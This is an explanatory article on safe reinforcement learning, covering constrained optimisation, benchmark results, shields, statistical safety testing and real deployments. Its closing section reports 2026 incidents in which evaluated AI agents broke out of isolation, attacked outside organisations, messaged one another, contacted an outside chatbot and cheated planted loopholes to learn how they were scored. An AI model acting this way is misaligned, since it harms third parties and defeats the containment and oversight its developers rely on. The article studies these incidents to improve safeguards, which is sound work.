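Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within arm's length of a person, and d is 25 such steps per shift. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty whose size, the multiplier λ, changes during training:

max_π min_{λ≥0} J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If λ is 0.5, one update goes as follows:

1. The robot works several shifts with its current policy. Its average cost is 40, which is 15 over the limit.
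2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. A shortcut through the canteen earns an extra reward of 1 but adds 2 steps near people, so it is worth 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The robot has no reason to take it more or less often.
3. The algorithm raises λ in proportion to the excess cost. With a step size of 0.01, λ becomes 0.5 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.65.

At the next update the shortcut is worth −0.3, so the robot starts to avoid it. If the average cost falls below 25, λ falls too, though never below zero.

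In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei prefer a limit to a fixed penalty because a designer can't tell in advance how safe a given penalty will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. However, the multiplier reacts only to costs that have already occurred. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) found that continually adjusting the multiplier made costs fluctuate, so agents did not consistently stay within the limit.

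### What an average limit allows

In many benchmarks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Very different policies can meet that limit.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with a cost above 25 | Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 50 unsafe steps in every second episode | 25 | 50% | 50 |
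| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | 500 |

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes alternatives including a probabilistic constraint, which requires the total cost to stay below a bound with at least a given probability. With a probability of 95% and a bound of 25, this constraint rejects the second policy but accepts the third, which is arguably the worst. A limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes would reject the third policy, but only one episode in twenty would contribute to the estimate of that average.

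The designer could instead set the cost to 1 for a fatal accident and 0 for everything else. If an accident ends the delivery, the expected cost per delivery is then the probability of an accident, and the limit d could be one in a million. But in a batch of a thousand deliveries the measured cost would almost always be zero, so λ would fall to zero and the robot would learn nothing about accidents.

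### Learning about danger by meeting it

An agent that starts with no knowledge of the dangers can learn about them only from the costs it incurs. If one fast turn in 1,000 at a blind corner ends in a collision, the robot makes about 1,000 such turns on average before its first collision. Ray and colleagues add that standard agents that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. The multiplier can contribute to these repeated unsafe experiences, because once the robot avoids the canteen, its cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks, and the shortcut becomes attractive again.

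In Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps. A robot that averaged exactly the limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 throughout training would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average rate of unsafe steps over all of training as well as the final policy's rate.

OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the *Safety Gym* benchmark describes the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The car's knowledge of what is dangerous then has to come from another source, such as a simulator, records of past accidents or a model of how the car moves.

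### Simple and complex tasks

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Level 2 has many more hazards than level 1. The table shows results for TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a policy-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier. Both columns are scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

| Environments | Return | Cost in excess of the limit |
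|---|---|---|
| All robots, level 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| All robots, level 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Point (a simple robot that turns and drives), both levels | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Car (two driven wheels), both levels | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Doggo (four legs), both levels | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The agents stayed close to the limit everywhere, but earned much less reward in the harder environments. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because even the best safe policy has to take more detours when there are more hazards. With Doggo, the agents apparently also had trouble learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time. The tasks and levels were the same as for Point, and the unconstrained version of the same algorithm earned 0.69 with Doggo, so walking itself was learnable.

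A theoretical guarantee did not ensure safety either. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes Constrained Policy Optimization as a landmark method because it aims to keep every policy update safe. On Safety Gym, the method still had 59% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors.

These 2019 results come from three runs per environment, with settings tuned by hand. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 algorithms in 54 environments, using a newer benchmark of the same name. The trade-off has persisted. For example, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two earlier methods earned better returns there than its own method but found no policy within the limit.

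HASARD uses first-person images from the video game Doom. In one of its six environments, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. Unconstrained PPO scored 50.8 on level 1 and 53.2 on level 3, so the harder level offered at least as much reward to an agent that ignored safety. P3O, which penalises the agent for exceeding the safety limit, stayed within that limit on all three levels, but its reward fell from 37.9 on level 1 to 31.9 on level 2 and 14.3 on level 3.

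The safety limit alone doesn't explain this drop. Tomilin and colleagues trained another method, PPOPID, directly on level 3 for 300 million steps, and it scored 6.7. When they divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels, it scored 18.8 on level 3 and still stayed within the safety budget. A much better safe policy was therefore possible than the one direct training produced.

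*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels, with 500 million training steps and ten runs per setting. The table shows the share of tasks in which each method's average cost was below 25.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
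| PPO with a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| FOCOPS (limits how far each update moves the policy) | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| CRPO (alternates between raising reward and cutting cost) | 75% | 62% | 38% |

The fixed penalty worked well on level 1 and badly on level 3, as Ray and colleagues' argument would predict. PPO with a multiplier was the safest method on the harder levels, but never earned the highest reward among the safe methods on those levels. An agent can often avoid costs by doing very little, so a safety rate needs to be reported with the reward, just as a generalisation gap needs to be reported with the score of random play. Each task accounts for 12.5 points, so small differences between levels mean little.

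Learning from images reduced both reward and safety. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, even when it could ignore the safety limit. The ranking of methods also depends on tuning. On one task, changing a general PPO setting raised the reward of three safe methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

A stricter limit makes the trade-off clearer. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) sets the limit at 0 instead of 25 on Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks and reports that earlier methods either ran into obstacles or got stuck.

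### Dangers in unseen environments

All these agents were trained and tested on nearly unlimited variations of the same kind of layout. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents that have seen only a few environments avoid familiar dangers in new ones. Their first test used five-by-five grids with one goal and one lava cell. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

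DQN agents still entered the lava in new grids after training on 1,000 grids. When they failed to reach the goal, they often ended in the lava rather than running out of time. Agents that saw the whole map instead of only the cells around them solved more new grids, but entered the lava about as often.

Averaging the value estimates of nine networks reduced catastrophes in the grids, so that a single network's overestimate was less likely to send the agent into the lava. Training a classifier to block dangerous actions also reduced catastrophes. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the classifier solved fewer new grids than ordinary DQN, probably because the classifier also blocked safe actions.

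In a simplified CoinRun with 10 to 200 training levels, combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML, the Oxford group that ran the study, explains that a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air. Averaging the agents may also make successive actions less consistent, which matters more when the character has momentum.

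Kenton and colleagues then used the five value networks to predict catastrophes, with the score

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. Disagreement between the networks (σ) improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, or with more training levels. Unfortunately, a warning one step before a five-step jump ends comes too late to prevent the fall. A person who was supposed to take over would need the earlier predictions, which were less accurate.

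### Guarantees from a model

Reachability analysis finds the states from which an agent can avoid danger forever. It starts with S₀, all states that are not themselves dangerous, and repeatedly removes those from which danger has become unavoidable:

Sₖ₊₁ = { s in Sₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in Sₖ }.

When no more states drop out, the remaining set is safe. For example, the delivery robot needs 41 cm to stop from two metres a second, so at that speed it is already outside the safe set when it is 30 cm from a wall, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

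Computers usually do this calculation on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a grid in d dimensions has 100^d cells.

| What the model includes | Dimensions | Cells | One pass at a million cells a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a wall, speed | 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| Robot's position (2), heading and speed, and a person's position (2) | 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| The same with a second person | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |

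The calculation usually needs many passes. Ten points per dimension would cut the six-dimensional grid to a million cells, but each cell would cover a wide range of positions and speeds. To keep the safety guarantee, the algorithm would have to reject any cell that might contain an unsafe state, so the robot might hardly be allowed to move.

The guarantee also holds only when the model's assumptions are true. If the calculation assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, the guarantee does not apply on ice. Including friction as another dimension would multiply the number of cells by 100.

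### Shields and cheaper certificates

A shield checks each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. If any possible next state is outside the safe set, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the agent inside it. The agent can then explore without entering dangerous states, because the shield identifies them from the model.

Shielding need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that training under a safety filter eventually reaches the same performance as training directly under hard constraints. But a shield that assumes every floor is icy would still slow the robot on dry ones. An agent trained behind a shield may also be dangerous without it, because it never had to learn which actions to avoid.

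For larger problems, a neural network can replace the grid. The network learns a function h that must be negative in dangerous states, and wherever h ≥ 0, some action must keep h from becoming negative. If these conditions hold everywhere, the states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set. But training checks the conditions only at sampled states, and a million samples in six dimensions are no denser than a grid with ten points per dimension. Proving that the conditions also hold between the samples can again take a great deal of computation.

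Kenton and colleagues used a classifier as a simpler learned shield, with no safety guarantee. It recognised only immediately dangerous actions, so it could not block an action that would inevitably lead to catastrophe many steps later.

Another option is to divide the problem. Three separate two-dimensional grids have 30,000 cells in total, while one six-dimensional grid has 10¹². This works if the parts don't affect each other, or if the calculation for each part assumes the worst that the others could do. Two robots that keep to separate lanes need no joint calculation. In a shared corridor, each robot would have to assume that the other might swerve, and both might stop. Ignoring the interaction would let them move, but the safety guarantee would no longer hold.

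### Proving safety by testing

Testing does not require a model. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

CRAX averaged each final policy's cost over 128 episodes. Even if none of those episodes contained a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a disaster. If each trial is a five-minute delivery, one robot would need 29 years to complete them, and a hundred robots would need about three and a half months. If one trial ends in disaster, the number required rises to about 4.7 million.

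Unlike the grid, this number does not depend on how many states the environment has. Three million deliveries without a failure give the same bound in a corridor as in a city, provided that the trials are independent and resemble the deliveries the robot will make later. Those conditions are much harder to meet in a city. If all three million deliveries took place in the same 200 buildings, they would count as only 200 independent trials of how the robot handles a new building, and it could still fail regularly in 1.5% of buildings.

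A fast simulator makes the trials faster to run. CRAX peaks at a million steps a second on two of its tasks, and at that speed three million episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 50 minutes. However, these trials would bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

### New conditions and new versions

Suppose wet floors made up 1% of the test deliveries but make up 20% of real ones. Three million trials without a failure then include 30,000 on wet floors, which is only enough to show that the failure rate there is below one in 10,000. If the robot fails only on wet floors, its overall failure rate in use could be one in 50,000, twenty times the limit that the test seemed to establish. In general, if no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most w times the rate in testing. No such limit exists if a situation that never occurred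 in testing can occur in use, and an opponent can make a very rare situation common.

Changing the agent weakens the evidence too. Suppose an update changes the robot's behaviour in 1% of deliveries. The old tests didn't cover the new behaviour, so the new version could fail in all of those deliveries. If the engineer can identify the affected deliveries, 30,000 trials of them without a failure would bound the added failure rate at one in a million. If not, the engineer needs to run three million trials on the new version. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may change again before its tests are finished.

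### Testing rare events faster

Most deliveries on dry, level floors reveal little about accidents. Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for how often they really occur. If x is a test situation, P(x) its real frequency, Q(x) its frequency in the test and F(x) the chance of failure, then

failure rate = E_Q[ F(x)P(x)/Q(x) ],

where the average runs over situations drawn from the test.

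Suppose the robot can fail only when the floor is slippery, the ramp is steep and the parcel is heavy, a combination that occurs in one of every 1,000 deliveries. To show an overall failure rate below one in a million, the engineer needs to show a rate below one in 1,000 for this combination. That takes 3,000 failure-free trials under these conditions instead of three million across all deliveries.

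The reduction in trials depends on knowing how common the combination is. If it actually occurs in one delivery in 100, the true failure rate could be ten times higher than the engineer believes. The test must also include every situation in which the robot can fail. Otherwise Q(x) is zero in some situations where F(x) is not, and the formula misses those failures no matter how many trials are run.

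Another method restarts a simulator from recorded near misses. If one delivery in 1,000 has a near miss and one near miss in 1,000 ends in an accident, this method needs roughly 200,000 runs, instead of 100 million, to observe about a hundred near misses and a hundred accidents. But the method counts only accidents that begin with what the engineer defined as a near miss. A tester listing dangers for the simulated runner would probably have included collisions and trips, but not an opponent lying on the ground several metres away.

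## Learning agents in real-world use

A robot that passes every test in a simulator may still fail in a real building, where its camera images arrive late and its wheels wear down. Mankowitz, Dulac-Arnold and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, describe nine challenges that engineers face when they move an agent to a real system:

1. learning from few interactions
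2. delays in sensors, actions or rewards
3. states and actions with many dimensions
4. limits that the agent should rarely or never break
5. conditions that are hidden or change over time
6. objectives that conflict or that nobody has specified well
7. choosing actions fast enough
8. learning from existing records alone
9. explaining decisions to the people who run the system

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) simulated all of these difficulties except the last. They tested them separately and then combined most of them.

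### Difficulties one at a time and together

The four tasks were to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Two standard algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, trained for 30,000 episodes on each task.

Delaying observations or actions quickly lowered the return. Delaying rewards did less harm, and except with the humanoid, the return fell significantly only once the delay reached about 100 steps. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the observations had little effect on final performance, although irrelevant dimensions did lower performance in *MDP Playground*. The agents learned to control the four-legged robot sooner than the walker, even though the four-legged robot has 78 observed numbers and 12 actions, compared with the walker's 18 and 6. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the four-legged robot's greater stability.

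The easy combination delays observations and actions by three steps each and rewards by ten. It also adds a little noise, ten irrelevant numbers, small changes to the robot's body and occasional sensor failures. The agents performed close to their best with any one of these alone. The table shows D4PG's average return with all of them together, and with stronger versions.

| Task | No added difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
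|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The easy combination cost D4PG between 21% and 89% of its return. DMPO lost between 43% and nearly everything.

Some of this loss may come from small, independent losses multiplying. If ten difficulties each reduced the return by 5%, about 60% of it would remain, which is not far above the results for the pole and the walker. But some difficulties also make each other worse. With both delays, an action takes effect when the observation it was based on is six steps old. This probably matters most for the humanoid, which falls over easily.

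These agents had no special way of handling delays or missing data, so agents that did might lose less performance. Still, an engineer who tests each difficulty separately could badly overestimate how well the agent will work.

Learning from records alone was also hard, and not only in the largest tasks. D4PG failed on all four tasks. CRR, a method that imitates the better recorded actions, did reasonably well with the walker and the four-legged robot but failed with the humanoid and the pole, which has only five observed numbers and one action.

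### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, and sensors measure its shape only indirectly. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They then ran the policies on the machine without further training.

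The researchers limited the task in several ways. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 0.087 seconds. The simulator included delays, sensor noise and voltage errors, and it varied properties such as the plasma's pressure within ranges based on past experiments. A simulated run ended early, with a penalty, if the plasma broke an operating limit or entered conditions that the researchers knew the simulator represented badly, so the policy learned to avoid both.

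In a 0.9-second test, the typical error was 0.75 cm in the shape of the plasma and 0.62 kA in the plasma's current, well within the researchers' goals of 2 cm and 5 kA. The policy made about 9,000 decisions in that time, but it received new measurements at every step, so it could correct small errors before they grew.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, says that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional controllers, including lower accuracy and long training times. The paper's changes to the method improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and made training for new tasks at least three times as fast.

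In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for DIII-D, an American tokamak. Each controller held one target shape and worked with only one arrangement of the coil wiring. The researchers tested them at the end of discharges, after other scientists' experiments had finished.

In the first session, one controller kept the plasma centred even with more heating than in its reference case, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. For the second session, the researchers changed how they varied temperature and density in training. The new controllers kept the shape within 1.5 cm of the target, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma's centre. The reference discharges and the sensors also changed between sessions, so the new training may not explain all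 the improvement.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tried a much wider range of targets, though only in simulation. One policy had to enlarge a small plasma touching the wall of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, then detach it from the wall and hold it in a requested shape. A policy that never tried to detach the plasma would still earn a fairly high reward, so they added a bonus for every step after detachment. They then tested 1,024 combinations of eleven target values.

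| Target current | Plasma detached | Still detached at the end (1.2 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 58% |

Two of the eleven values, the current and the plasma's radius, predicted most of the failures to detach. The researchers fitted a rule in which a 300 kA plasma was likely to detach at any radius they tested, but a 350 kA plasma needed a radius of at least 34 cm. They believe many of the high-current targets are not feasible without extra heating. If so, a better policy could not reach them either. This doesn't explain why a quarter of the plasmas at lower currents failed to stay detached.

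### A heating network that did worse in reality

A factory's heating network seems much easier to control than a plasma. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a deployment at a research factory in Darmstadt. The agent controls a boiler, a heat store and two units that produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes it chooses one of three settings for each of these four components, so there are only 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

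The engineers also required the heat and power units to run for at least three hours at a time. If the temperature in a second, passive store left its permitted range, the ordinary rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range. The agent trained with PPO in a simulator that matched the real system's total electricity and gas use to within about 6% over two days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
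|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the agent did better than the rules on every measure except the length of the runs. In the real tests it did better only on emissions, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. Each real test lasted only three days and the starting conditions differed, so the small differences in cost may not mean much, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. It may be that the simulator predicted total energy use almost correctly but got the temperature at a given moment wrong.

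The agent also repeatedly switched the heat store between charging and discharging, and it never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the system stable but didn't exploit changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the agent lacked forecasts and gave too little weight to later savings. They add that operators may distrust a controller that behaves so differently from the one they know.

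This reversal is a reason for caution about simulated benchmarks. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) modelled six real-world problems and found standard algorithms competitive with rule-based controllers. PPO was better than the rules at meeting water demand and avoiding overflows at a dam, and it earned more from a battery on a small power grid, though its profits varied widely. Two tabular methods, including Q-learning, reduced waiting times for a lift. But the rules were simple, such as always releasing the maximum amount of water or sending the lift to the longest queue. These results show that the algorithms can learn the simulated tasks, but not that they would outperform an experienced operator or work on a real dam.

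### Services that learn from their users

In other deployments, agents learn from real use instead of a simulator. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes two such deployments. In one, the taxi service Lyft uses reinforcement learning to decide which driver to send to each rider, and updates its estimates from the results. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies and compared the outcomes. The company attributes more than $30 million in extra annual revenue to the new system.

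Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' responses and update the model every one and a half to two hours. One update cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

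### Whether narrow environments explain the successes

One explanation for these results is that reinforcement learning works when engineers make the environment narrow enough. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where an agent can practise extensively, in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and where conditions change little afterwards.

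| System | When it decides | What it chooses | What stays fixed | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | 10,000 times a second | Voltages for 19 coils | The machine | Conventional controller starts the plasma |
| DIII-D | 4,000 times a second | Commands for 18 coils | Machine, wiring and target shape | Tests only at the end of discharges |
| Heating network | Every three minutes | One of 81 combinations | The equipment | Rule-based fallback |
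| Lyft | At each ride request | A driver | The kind of decision | Comparison with the old policy |
| Cursor Tab | At each request | A code suggestion | Each reward depends on one suggestion | The user can reject it |

The tokamak results partly support this explanation. Each controller was built for one machine, and those on DIII-D became less precise outside their training conditions. Behdin and colleagues also point out that the policies for stratospheric balloons and tokamaks did all their learning before deployment. They argue that this worked because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployments were short or local.

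The tokamak controllers had to deal with instability, hidden information and many continuous actions. The heating network had far fewer actions and much more time for each decision, yet its agent did worse than the rules it replaced. Lyft and Cursor Tab face large, changing environments, though Cursor Tab avoids a long horizon by treating each suggestion as a separate decision.

Realistic practice therefore seems to matter more than a small environment. The tokamak controllers had simulators accurate enough for the task, while Lyft and Cursor Tab learn from huge numbers of real decisions with measurable results. The heating agent trained in a less reliable simulator, and the benefit of storing heat could come hours later.

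Five cases can't settle the question, especially since companies and researchers are more likely to publish successes. None of these projects tested the same agent in both a narrow and a wide version of its real environment. They also measured success differently, from centimetres of error to revenue.

### Learning after deployment

Most deployed policies stop learning when they go into use. Behdin and colleagues argue that they should continue if they still receive a reliable reward and face an environment too large to master in advance. They give four reasons why conditions change:

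- The agent's own actions change the environment. When Lyft sends a driver across town, fewer drivers remain where that one started.
- Demand, seasons and equipment change for other reasons.
- People change what they want from the agent.
- Situations arise that never occurred in training.

In one toy example, a pendulum's joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning adjusts. Periodic retraining would also help, but performance can fall between retrainings, and people have to notice the fall and decide when to retrain.

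The main safety objection to an agent that keeps learning after release is that it may no longer behave as it did in tests, whereas engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly beforehand. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it gets worse as the world changes. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy.

Their reply is a good argument against leaving a policy unchanged for years, but each new version still has to be tested. By the earlier arithmetic, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Cursor Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so its developers could in principle collect that much evidence between updates. A delivery robot would complete 24 five-minute deliveries in the same time. A bad code suggestion is also usually easier to undo than a collision,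 so Cursor can accept finding some failures after release.

Exploration can also drive users away. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an app that sends health advice at moments when it might help. If the app experiments with too many unwelcome messages, the user may delete it. The reward can also become misleading, because a recommender that keeps learning from clicks may get more reward by changing what its users like than by serving them better. For the delivery robot, retraining on a schedule and testing each version before release is probably the better choice for now.

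### Agents with an open environment

Engineers can list everything a tokamak controller controls, but a language-model agent with a command line and a network connection can affect any system it manages to reach, including ones the designers of its task didn't consider.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gives its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations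 during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies then paused some training. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), linked this pause to an agent in training that had contacted an outside chatbot.

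An agent's environment is everything it can act on, even if its designers intended it to be smaller. In these cases, it included other organisations' computers. Tests that assume an agent will stay within the intended environment provide little evidence of what it will do outside it.

However, the incidents don't show that a more complex environment caused the behaviour. The agents were also very capable, some had been told to find security weaknesses, and the barriers around them had failed. Models cheated in the text games with planted loopholes even though those environments had only a few files. A better test would give the same agent the same task with different numbers of reachable simulated systems and count how often it acted outside its instructions. It would also need to include runs where nothing went wrong, which incident reports usually leave out.

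### Practical choices and their costs

An engineer can narrow the task to make an agent more reliable. If the EAST policy accepted only targets up to 300 kA, the share of plasmas still detached at the end would rise from 58% to about 74%, but its users would lose a third of the range of currents. Limiting the heating agent to three settings per component made it more stable, but may have ruled out better ways to run the network. A narrow controller also has to be replaced more often. Subbotin and colleagues need a new one for each wiring arrangement, although training takes less than a day on a small computing cluster.

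Widening the training conditions, however, can slow learning, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found when they varied the robot's body over a wider range. The tokamak researchers limited this slowdown by varying only the conditions they could not control and basing the ranges on real measurements. Good simulated training can reduce the need for real practice. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot-grasping project that needed 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000.

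The DIII-D tests and Lyft's comparisons show how to introduce a policy in stages. Doing so limits the damage from early mistakes but delays the benefits. A short trial can also miss important conditions, as in the heating network, where three days could not cover a full week of factory demand.

Permissions matter most when an agent's mistakes are hard to undo. The heating network's fallback worked outside the policy, so it didn't depend on the agent having learned the limit, while TCV's policy learned its limits through training. Using both approaches is sensible because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn, an agent that hasn't learned the limit may rely on the fallback. For a language-model agent, the equivalent external safeguard is to block access to outside systems and provide only the passwords its task requires, but this prevents legitimate work that needs more access. The 2026 incidents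 suggest that engineers should also try to break through these barriers before an agent does.

Monitoring helps only if someone can respond in time. An operator could watch a heating network that changes its settings every three minutes, but a plasma controller makes 30,000 decisions in three seconds, so any safeguard for it has to be automatic. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.
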